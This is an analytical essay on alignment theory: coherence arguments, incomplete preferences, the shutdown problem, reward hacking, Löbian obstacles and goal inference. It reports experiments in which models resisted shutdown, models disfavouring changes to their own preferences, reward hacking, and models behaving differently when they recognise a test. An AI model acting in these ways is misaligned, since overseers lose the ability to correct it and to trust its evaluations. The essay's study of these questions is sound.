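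Philosophers call this a money pump. The agent has followed a dominated strategy, meaning another available strategy (here, refusing every trade) would have been better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. No utility function fits these preferences, because the utility of A would have to be greater than itself. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats a version by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which someone with circular preferences among San Francisco, San Jose and Oakland wastes a lot of money on taxis.

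Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, generalizes from examples of this kind. A hospital administrator who cares only about how many lives he saves can spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one life, or $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three. If he buys the transplant and turns down the machine, he could have saved more lives for less money. Unless his choices fit some consistent price per life, he could usually save more people by moving the money around. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the price is only approximate when the options are large compared with the budget.

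The argument also works for an agent that wants several things. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, and then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange. She has lost three apples and gained nothing, however much she values oranges, because she gave four apples for each orange and then traded two oranges away for fewer apples than that.

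Yudkowsky expects the same pressure to apply to advanced AI. He concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but he thinks people might be unable to spot the remaining lapses of a much more capable agent, so it would look to them like an expected utility maximizer. Many authors go on to argue that such an agent would probably gather resources and resist attempts to switch it off or change its goals.

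### What the cited theorems prove

Thornley objects that the central claim has no theorem behind it. He takes a coherence theorem to be a proof that any agent whose behaviour cannot be described as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. He then checks the results that people usually cite:

| Result | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey | Expected utility describes preferences that satisfy certain axioms | Any link to dominated strategies |
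| Dutch book arguments | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | Any limit on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms behave like probabilities | Any limit on preferences, or any link to dominated strategies |
| The complete class theorem | A policy avoids domination if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities | A reason to accept completeness and transitivity, which it assumes |

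The complete class theorem comes closest, but it doesn't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences. Thornley traces the mistaken claim to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro tried to derive expected utility from avoiding losses alone and overlooked the need to assume completeness.

### Incomplete preferences

Completeness allows an agent to be indifferent between two options, but it rules out what Thornley calls a preferential gap. If an agent is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to either pot settles the choice. If it has a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may leave it just as undecided. An agent with such a gap will still end up with one of the two if it has to choose, so completeness requires more than the ability to choose.

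Gaps seem to allow a money pump of their own. Suppose an agent prefers the egg with a dollar (A+) to the egg alone (A), but has a gap between the album (B) and each of them. It starts with A+. Since it doesn't prefer A+ to B, it may trade A+ for B. Since it doesn't prefer B to A, it may then trade B for A. It would then have lost a dollar, even if it knew from the start which trades were coming.

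However, the agent doesn't have to make both trades. Thornley proposes that it never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, an agent that has given up A+ refuses A and keeps the album. Refusing A doesn't leave it worse off by its own standards, because it doesn't prefer A to B.

The rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what it will be offered, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose that it can either take X now or move on and choose between Y and Z. It moves on only if at least one of them is no worse than X. If Y is worse than X, the rule requires it to take Z, which would go against its preferences only if it preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and the agent would not have moved on. An agent that doesn't know its future options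 or can't predict its choices may lose out, but one can blame its ignorance instead of its preferences.

The rule makes an agent's behaviour depend on its past. An agent that holds B may swap B for A if it has never turned down A+, but not if it has. The agent therefore has to remember what it has turned down.

### Replies to Thornley

In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gave money-pump arguments for all four axioms. His argument for completeness uses the same sequence of trades, which Ruth Chang had suggested in 1997. Gustafsson wants to show that rationality requires the axioms, and for that it may be enough that incomplete preferences permit the loss, even if they don't force it. Alignment theorists, however, need to predict what advanced agents will do, and an agent that follows Thornley's rule will not make the losing trades. Gustafsson also notes that his arguments for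 transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences either.

A critic commenting on Thornley's essay offered a short theorem. If an agent has a price for switching between any two possible worlds, and no sequence of switches lets someone extract money from it indefinitely, then its preferences cannot be cyclic. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it rules out only cycles, which is much less than establishing expected utility. The critic had already pointed out that the theorem assumes completeness by assuming that the agent always has a price.

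The two then agreed on most of the substance, including that no coherence theorem exists in Thornley's sense. The critic thought the definition odd and doubted that earlier authors had meant anything so strong. Arbital uses the term more broadly, to include theorems that connect a consistent pattern of choices with a mathematical structure, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's. But the wider definition doesn't help anyone predict that an advanced agent will have a utility function.

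Another objection, which applies even if all four axioms hold, is that any history of behaviour maximizes some utility function, namely one that ranks that history above all others. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits Rohin Shah with discussing this point. A robot that only twitches could be maximizing the utility of twitching. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates the difficulty with a traveller who pays an airline and ends up back at home. The airline could claim to have pumped her for money, but she wanted the trip.

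Money pumps therefore work only against agents that care about things like money and possessions rather than the whole sequence of events. Yudkowsky assumes such preferences in each of his examples. The second AI Impacts essay still argues that there is a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, but anyone using it to predict an agent's actions has to say what the agent's preferences are about.

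### Switching an agent off

The argument over completeness matters in practice because some researchers want to build agents with incomplete preferences. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why this is difficult.

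In the first theorem, the agent can leave the button alone or interfere with it. Suppose people will press it with probability 0.5 if the agent leaves it alone and 0.1 if the agent interferes, and the agent's utility is 10 if it stays on and 4 if it shuts down. Leaving the button alone then has an expected utility of 7, and interfering has one of 9.4. Thornley's proof doesn't need a utility function, but it does require that the agent's preferences be transitive and not depend on which other options are available, that the agent look one step ahead, and that it favour better chances of better outcomes. The agent must also be indifferent to shifts of probability between outcomes it is indifferent between, and it must not mind interfering with the button for its own sake. Such an agent will try to prevent people from pressing the button if it prefers staying on, and try to cause them to press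 it if it prefers shutting down.

The second theorem shows that an agent with complete preferences can rarely be indifferent between a short life and a long one. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can find between zero and five in either a short life or a long one. It prefers more facts to fewer when the lengths are equal. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short life and three in a long one, it must prefer four facts in a long life to three in a short one. Each short life can therefore tie with at most one long life, so at most six of the 36 pairs can be ties. In the other 30 or more, the agent cares whether someone presses the button.

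According to the third theorem, an agent that will accept a small loss now for a larger gain later will, in some cases, also accept a loss now to influence whether the button is pressed later. The more patient the agent is, the larger the loss it will accept. Patience also makes an agent useful, so designers cannot easily do without it.

The second and third theorems both assume completeness, so Thornley suggests training agents to violate it. An agent with a preferential gap between every short life and every long one could still prefer more facts to fewer between lives of the same length, but no number of extra facts would give it a reason to prolong its life.

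Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes an attempt by Carissa Cullen and colleagues to train such agents. They used small grid worlds in which an agent collects coins and can press a button to lengthen the game. They scored each agent on two measures. Neutrality depends on the probability *P*(*l*) that the agent brings about a game of length *l*:

$$\text{Neutrality}=-\sum_l P(l)\log_2 P(l)$$

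With two possible lengths, this measure is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and about 0.47 if it chooses one 90 per cent of the time. Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects, as a fraction of the most it could expect to collect in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

Thorstad objects that these agents perform much worse than ordinary ones. Suppose the short game offers one coin and the long game a hundred. A neutral agent chooses each game half the time and averages about 50 coins, while an ordinary agent lengthens the game and collects a hundred. Both receive the maximum score for usefulness, because the measure compares an agent only with others that had the same amount of time. Cullen and her colleagues acknowledge that this measure differs from the everyday meaning of "useful".

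Thorstad also doubts that the first theorem shows what some people think it does. He argues that a request to shut down is evidence that continuing may be dangerous, and that an agent that cares about people's wishes would take the request into account. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. An agent like this would mind disobeying the request, so it would not satisfy Thornley's condition about interfering with the button. Thornley considers this possibility in his own paper, but thinks it would be hard to confirm that training had instilled an aversion to interference strong and general enough to rely on. They disagree mainly about how much concern for human wishes ordinary training produces, which the theorem cannot settle.

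Experiments give a partial answer for models released in 2025. Thorstad discusses a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting entirely once the instructions explained how to comply. Much of the resistance therefore seems to have come from unclear instructions rather than a settled preference for staying on.

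*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the shutdown problem as a game in which the machine aims to satisfy a person's preferences. Its title calls two of the four axioms into question. Incomplete preferences violate completeness, and non-Archimedean utilities, under which some goods outweigh any amount of others, violate continuity.

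### Preferences in language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether 23 language models had preferences that a utility function could describe. They used 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the order reversed and combined the answers.

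They then fitted a model in which each outcome *x* has a utility that varies around an average μ with a spread σ. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the averages are the same. This described the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a circle, compared with the 25 per cent that random answers would produce. The utilities of gambles also came closer to the expected utilities of their outcomes as models grew. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

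Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny this preference when asked directly. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their own strongest preferences had been reversed. The researchers do not take this to mean that present models actively resist such changes.

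The study is good evidence that these models' answers are not cyclic, but weak evidence that their preferences are complete. A model that can answer only "A" or "B" cannot express a preferential gap. The researchers use decisiveness as a proxy for completeness, but an agent with gaps could also choose decisively, for instance by habit. A better test would be to improve one option slightly and check whether the choice shifts, as in the example of the egg and the album. The study also measured stated preferences, mostly through single-word answers, and did not offer the models a sequence of trades.

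### Whether errors become more coherent

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied coherence in a different sense, by asking whether a model that fails does so in the same way each time. They divided a model's error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers scatter when it repeats the task. Their measure of incoherence is variance divided by total error. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose errors are all scatter scores 1. Since this is a ratio, a model can become more incoherent even as it improves. If its total error falls from 0.20 to 0.10 while its variance falls only from 0.10 to 0.08, its incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

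They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning. Harder questions need longer reasoning, which could explain this, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half was considerably more incoherent but about equally accurate.

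Model size had a less consistent effect. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose, but Hägele and colleagues describe that trend as noisy. In another experiment, they trained models of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. Larger models reduced bias faster than variance, as if they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

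With o4-mini, averaging several attempts reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of attempts but left bias unchanged. If variance made up half of a model's error, averaging ten attempts would reduce its share to about 9 per cent. But an agent acting in the world often cannot undo an action and try again.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond their tests, in which the right answer was nearly always well defined. They also worry that bias would dominate if developers trained a capable model towards the wrong objective. The models they tested are also from 2025, and systems released since are considerably more capable.

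These findings do not contradict those of Mazeika and colleagues. A model could rank 500 outcomes consistently and still make different errors each time it attempts a long programming task, and an agent with circular preferences could lose money the same way every time. Neither study tested Yudkowsky's prediction that capable models avoid dominated strategies.

### Which premise carries the weight

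Coherence only partly passes the five-question test drawn from the physics. Counting what an agent with circular preferences has left proves that it has lost money. Nobody has such a proof for an agent with preferential gaps, because it can avoid the loss by following Thornley's rule.

Inconsistency also does less damage here than in physics. A probability of 1.3 is always meaningless, but an agent with circular preferences loses nothing until it meets a series of offers that exploits them. Designers may reasonably expect such offers to be rare, or train the agent to refuse them.

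The case for coherence depends mostly on completeness. Expected utility requires it, the complete class theorem assumes it, and Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms rely on it. It has little independent support, since the money pump for completeness doesn't force the agent to lose and the experiments on language models don't test for gaps in preferences. Completeness is optional, as is the assumption behind renormalizability that a theory holds at all energies.

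An agent can also avoid the constraint by caring about whole histories, like the traveller who pays to come home, or by having no preferences of the relevant kind. Even an agent that satisfies all four axioms could want almost anything, including to be switched off. To rule out many of these possibilities, a theorist has to add assumptions about what the agent values and support them with evidence from how developers train it.

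Unlike physicists, who cannot choose whether nature has a cutoff, engineers may be able to choose whether an agent has complete preferences. So far, Cullen and her colleagues have shown this only for simple agents in grid worlds.

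## Impossibility theorems, self-reference and intellectual taste in alignment theory

Unlike coherence, other proposed constraints in alignment theory have full proofs. Several are impossibility theorems, which show that a method cannot work under stated premises. Anyone can check whether such a theorem follows from its premises, but the proof cannot establish whether those premises describe the AI systems people build.

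### Inferring goals from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a high score. The reward function determines the score, and the policy is the rule the system uses to pick its actions. Engineers who can't write down what people want may try to infer a reward function from a person's policy. They usually assume that people choose well apart from random errors, but people also make systematic mistakes.

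Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether a machine could infer the mistakes along with the goals. They describe a person as a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns *R* into a policy. Suppose Ann always picks coffee over tea. She may value coffee at 1 and tea at 0 and choose the better drink. She may instead value coffee at −1 and tea at 0 and perversely choose the worse one, or she may value neither and act from habit. In general, if −*p* is the planner that does with any reward function what *p* does with its negative, then

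$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)$$

Watching Ann for longer doesn't help, because the two descriptions agree in every possible situation. For every reward function, some planner produces the observed behaviour.

Occam's razor hardly favors the sensible description of Ann over the perverse one, even though the perverse one sounds contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Two minus signs turn the sensible description into the perverse one, so the programs are almost equally long. Some absurd descriptions are probably shorter than the sensible one, such as that Ann is perfectly rational and her reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. A sensible description also has to say which of her choices are mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for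 goods, and a full account would have to specify the size of that effect for chocolate and for wine.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that simplicity cannot separate a reward function from its negative. They only conjecture that the sensible description is more complex than the absurd ones. Both claims require a "reasonable" programming language, because one could design a language in which the sensible description is a single symbol. Physicists face the same difficulty when they call an equation simple without choosing a measure of simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann instead compare their result to David Hume's argument that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is.

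The main way around this problem is to assume more. People routinely judge what others want, and they often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. Another way is to look at how someone reaches a decision. In their example, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want his money and think her cards will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think from his confidence that he will win. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but an observer could tell from her reasoning which one she has if they knew which part of it referred to the cards.

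Asking Alice what she wants doesn't avoid the theorem, because answering is also an action, and her answer is evidence of her wishes only if one assumes that she reports them honestly. Most engineers would gladly assume that people are mostly honest and do not systematically seek what they hate. The theorem shows that engineers need an assumption like this, but it doesn't show that a good one is hard to find.

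### When a proxy is safe to optimize

Even engineers who know what they want often have to train a system on a simplified score, called a proxy. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy score *J*₁ while lowering the expected true score *J*₂:

$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

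A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and cleaning each room has a true value of 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot can only clean a room or leave it alone. Raising the proxy score then means cleaning at least one more counted room, which makes up for any loss from not cleaning the kitchen.

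This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. If it cleans only the kitchen, it scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. If it instead cleans only the attic, half the time, it scores 0.5 on both. Switching from always cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic half the time therefore raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can choose among all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. The proof relies on the expected score being a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Random policies let the agent shift its behaviour slightly in every direction, so unless one of the two scores is constant or they always rise and fall together, some small shift raises one and lowers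 the other.

If only a finite list of policies is considered, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy doesn't help, because those also permit small shifts in every direction. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a guarantee for only two policies, the one that training produces and a reference policy. The guarantee is useful when those are the only options, but it doesn't cover anything else the system might do.

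A proxy without a guarantee against hacking may still perform well. Skalse and colleagues say their own definition of hackability is arguably too strict, because it counts behaviour that training would almost never produce. Under this definition, a dishwashing robot's proxy is hackable if the robot could score worse on it by solving climate change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a better one would start from a reasonable proxy and set a threshold for the true reward. Experiments are needed to find out how often hacking occurs. In one study that Skalse and colleagues cite, optimizing hand-made proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings.

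Restricting the policies is somewhat like giving a physical theory a cutoff, though Skalse and colleagues do not make this comparison. But physicists could use a constant in Fermi's theory to calculate where the theory fails, while engineers usually cannot tell from a proxy reward where it will fail.

### An agent that trusts only proofs

Theorists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, have studied what happens when an AI system designs its own successor. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, list this among the institute's research problems under the name Vingean reflection. An agent cannot predict exactly what a more capable successor will do, so it has to trust the successor on general grounds.

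In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that rely on formal proof. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the announcement of their draft, describes agents that approve the construction of similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They ran into a theorem that the logician Martin Löb had proved in the 1950s. Let *T* be a formal system strong enough for arithmetic, and let □*P* mean that *T* proves *P*. Then

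$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box P\to P),\ \text{then } T \text{ proves } P$$

Suppose a parent agent wants to build a successor that will press a button only after proving in *T* that pressing it is safe. To approve the design, the parent wants to prove that any button the successor proves safe is safe. For each button, this statement has the form □*P* → *P*. By Löb's theorem, the parent can prove it in *T* only for buttons that *T* can prove safe anyway. If one button is dangerous and *T* proves only truths, *T* cannot prove that button safe, so the parent cannot prove the general statement. The parent could check every button in advance, but then it would not need a more capable successor.

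The parent can instead use a stronger system, *T*₁, which adds the assumption that proofs in *T* are reliable. It can then trust a successor that uses *T*, but that successor has the same problem with the next generation. A line of agents that starts a hundred levels above *T* can continue for only a hundred generations, each using a weaker logic than its parent.

The theorem is not in dispute, but the premise that an agent acts only on formal proofs does not describe current AI systems, which learn from data and act on uncertain estimates. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, a post recruiting for research on tiling agents, preferred to assume that part of the learning algorithm stays fixed while the system it trains becomes more powerful. This avoids some of the difficulty but rules out unlimited self-modification.

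### Replacing proofs with probabilities

Stuart Armstrong pointed out that Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. However, standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes, and no real agent does. *Logical Induction* (2016) proposes a standard for reasoners without this knowledge, and *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives a shorter account.

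"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of one half. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that runs reasonably fast and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits over time. For example, suppose the reasoner always charges 30 cents for a share in the claim that a particular digit of π is a 7, when that digit is too distant to compute in time. A trader could sell all these shares. About one in ten would pay out, so the trader would make 20 cents a share on average. To avoid this, the reasoner has to bring its prices close to 10 cents.

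Garrabrant and colleagues show that an algorithm can meet this standard, and that a reasoner meeting it comes to strongly trust its own reasoning. The standard concerns the long run, so it guarantees little about beliefs on any particular day. It also covers beliefs, not actions, and *Logical Induction* calls it a "first step" towards models of agents that reason about themselves.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that choose what they would have wanted to commit to beforehand. They say that an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and one of each earns nothing. If the agent considers one choice at a time and thinks the other will be green with probability *q*,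 green is worth 10*q* and red is worth 5(1 − *q*). It therefore presses red whenever *q* is below one third, although two greens would pay more.

An agent that makes this mistake has a reason to modify itself. Demski and colleagues first assume that such cases don't occur and prove that the agent then has no reason to modify itself. But they admit that the agent's trust comes from "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good, and they then look for more realistic premises. They describe all their results as sketches.

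Löb's theorem plays a role here like that of Goldstone's theorem, which once seemed to be an obstacle to the Higgs mechanism. Löb's theorem remains true while researchers look for a framework to which it doesn't apply. Demski and colleagues don't make this comparison, and it is incomplete. Experiments later supported the Higgs mechanism, but nobody has yet built an agent on logical induction that shows the obstacle is gone in practice.

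### How much communication agreement takes

In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) asks how long it takes people and AI agents to agree on their goals, even if they are rational, cooperative and able to compute without limit. Each agent has its own probabilities for the *D* possible states of a task. The agents take turns announcing their estimates of some quantity, such as how good an outcome is, until the estimates differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

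When two agents start with the same probabilities, an earlier result by Scott Aaronson says that the number of messages need not depend on *D*. For agents that start with different probabilities, Nayebi gives a procedure that needs at most on the order of

$$D+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

messages. A task with 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion states. If the agents' computing power is limited and their messages are noisy, his estimates grow exponentially.

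These figures show how long particular procedures might take, but a better procedure might be faster. Nayebi also derives a minimum that applies to every procedure, which grows as *MN*² log(1/ε) bits for *M* tasks and *N* agents. This minimum does not depend on *D*, so it doesn't show that a large number of states makes agreement slow.

The factor of *N*² also looks too strong. In the example behind the proof, each agent holds a private number, and all must agree on a scaled total. Nayebi counts the bits each pair needs and adds them up. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, but one agent could collect the other 99 numbers, suitably rounded, and send back the total, using 198 short messages. The dependence on the number of tasks is better supported, since agreeing on a million unrelated quantities requires information about each. But people's goals are rarely so unrelated, and a machine that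 learns what someone means by "safe" in one task may not have to relearn it for the next.

Unlike most theorems about ideal agents, a minimum derived for them also holds for real agents, which can only do worse. But alignment requires more than agreement, because a machine could agree with a person about how good each outcome is and still pursue a different one.

### The case for exact definitions

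Alignment theorists also have preferences that no theorem imposes. *Agent foundations* describes the field as neither quite mathematics nor quite science, and points out that mathematicians decide which theorems matter partly on aesthetic grounds. Alignment theorists often prefer a single clean definition of a concept such as agency or optimization.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, defends this preference in *Why Agent Foundations?*. He is concerned about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stands for once people optimize it. He argues that some definitions, which he calls "True Names", avoid this problem because they capture the concept itself.

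Mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, is a good example. Suppose a secret number is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and engineers want a system's output to reveal nothing about it. If they require only zero correlation, the system can output the number's square. This meets the requirement but shows whether the secret is 0, which is about 0.92 of the 1.58 bits needed to identify it. If they require zero mutual information instead, the output cannot leak anything about the secret.

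A critic objected that real systems never reach zero, because anything that can interact will be at least slightly correlated. In the discussion recorded under *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth replied that Goodhart's law is a problem of generalization and not of approximation. If a proxy *û* is always within ε of the true utility *u*, then an agent that picks the outcome *x̂* with the highest *û* does nearly as well as one that picks the truly best outcome *x*\*:

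$$u(\hat x)\ \ge\ \hat u(\hat x)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ \hat u(x^*)-\varepsilon\ \ge\ u(x^*)-2\varepsilon$$

This answers the critic but weakens the case for exactness. A rough definition is enough if its error stays small everywhere, including in unusual situations that only a strong optimizer would find. The inequality also shows how strict Skalse and colleagues' standard is, because such a proxy may count as hackable even though optimizing it gives a result within 2ε of the best possible true value. Wentworth is right that a proxy offers no such guarantee if it matches the truth only in familiar cases. But precision alone doesn't provide one either, as another commenter pointed out, since zero correlation was already a precise mathematical condition.

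Participants in the alignment discussion themselves compared the search for these definitions with the search for a definition of force in 1665. The comparison fairly describes what theorists hope for, but physicists accepted Newton's concept of force because it helped predict the motions of planets and falling bodies. Proposed definitions of agency have no comparable record of prediction.

### Proof against testing

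Some theorists also prefer proof to statistical evidence. Their best argument concerns systems that modify themselves many times. If a system makes a billion changes and each has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, at least one change will almost certainly corrupt them. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent, the chance per change has to be below about 10⁻¹¹. Testers who see no failures in *n* independent trials can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so they would need about 300 billion trials without a failure to establish a rate that low.

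*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a different limit on testing. If a model can respond to signs that it is being evaluated, a finite set of tests may not distinguish an aligned model from one that behaves differently elsewhere. This follows almost immediately from the paper's assumption that some possible explanations of the model's behaviour agree on every test but differ outside the tests. Maxwell's imaginary law of gravity, which changes at midnight, fits all past observations in the same way. Physicists ignore that law, but developers have more reason to worry because a model, unlike a planet, can learn to recognize a test.

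*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues for a more demanding standard of evidence, in which a safety claim is a conjecture that has to survive severe tests, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave. On this view, if a system scores 99.9 per cent, the 0.1 per cent of cases it failed are more informative than the score.

Proof is valuable where the acceptable failure rate is too low to measure. But a proof concerns a mathematical model of the system, and someone still has to test whether the model is accurate. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the model omits something important, even a rigorous proof cannot justify a failure rate of 10⁻¹¹.

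### One utility function or many

Wentworth shares the taste for exact definitions but not the preference for describing every agent with a single utility function. In AXRP's podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he recalls trying to find the utility function of a financial market. He expected an ideal market to have one because nobody can pump money out of it, but he found an economic result showing that even such a market may have no "representative agent", a single agent whose preferences would reproduce the market's behaviour. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, based partly on a public debate between him and Yudkowsky, the Wentworth character complains that alignment researchers do not understand the most basic theory of agents.

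A committee of two people shows how this can happen. If it accepts a change only when neither member objects, no series of changes can leave it worse off than when it started. But it has preferential gaps, because it will not switch in either direction between two outcomes that the members rank differently.

Someone who prefers a single utility function can reply that the committee misses opportunities. Suppose it will receive one of two offers, with equal probability. One would raise the first member's utility by 3 and lower the second's by 1, and the other would do the reverse. The committee would refuse either offer and gain nothing. If the members agreed beforehand to accept whichever came, each would expect to gain 1. They would then be acting as if they maximized the sum of their utilities.

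The reply gives the members a reason to merge their preferences only if they can make a binding agreement and both expect to benefit. If the first offer had a 90 per cent chance of being made, the second member would expect to lose 0.6 and would refuse the agreement. A single utility function is therefore a convenient way to describe some agents, and adopting one may benefit some groups.

### Theorems and tastes under the five questions

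The test drawn from physics separates these theorems from the preferences, but it also shows that we can learn more about real systems from some of the theorems than from others.

| Claim | Is it provable? | What does violating it cost? | Do the premises fit systems that people build? | Which escapes exist? | How much does it exclude? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour alone does not fix goals | Yes, though the claim that sensible descriptions are more complex is a conjecture | A unique answer about what someone wants | Mostly, when a system learns only from behaviour | Assumptions about human rationality, or evidence about how people reason | Inference without such assumptions |
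| An imperfect proxy is not safe over all policies | Yes | A guarantee, though not necessarily good performance | Partly; the environment is finite and a true reward function exists | A short list of policies, limited optimization or tolerance of small losses | General guarantees for imperfect proxies |
| A proof-based agent cannot fully trust a successor with the same proof system | Yes | The ability to approve a successor without checking its every action | No, since current systems do not act only on proofs | A stronger logic, probabilities or a fixed learning algorithm | Endless chains of such agents |
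| Agreement takes longer as tasks multiply | Yes for unrelated tasks; the dependence on the number of agents is doubtful | Speed | Only as a best case | Tasks that share a structure | Fast agreement about very many unrelated things |
| Concepts need exact definitions | No | Reliability, if the errors are large where an optimizer looks | Unknown | A small error everywhere | Nothing by itself |
| Proof is better than testing | No | Confidence about very rare failures | Only as far as the mathematical model is accurate | Severe tests and limits on what a system can do | Nothing by itself |
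| An agent has one utility function | No, and some markets are counterexamples | Sometimes, gains from agreeing in advance | Unclear | Incomplete preferences | Nothing by itself |

The goal-inference theorem and the proxy theorem come closest to being binding constraints. Engineers cannot infer goals without assumptions, and they cannot guarantee that every improvement on an imperfect proxy is a real improvement. Both theorems mainly rule out unconditional claims, as the unitarity limit ruled out only theories that were both complete and weakly interacting. The Löbian obstacle applies only to designers who choose to build agents that rely on proof.

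Physicists had stronger evidence for their premises than any of these theorists has. When Lee, Quigg and Thacker derived their limit on the Higgs mass in 1977, quantum mechanics had passed about fifty years of tests, and special relativity had passed even more. They still had to assume that both held at energies no accelerator had reached. Alignment theorists often choose premises because those premises make a problem solvable, and the systems that concern them most do not exist yet. Nobody has comparable evidence that a future AI system will maximize a fixed reward function, or that it will refuse to act without a proof.
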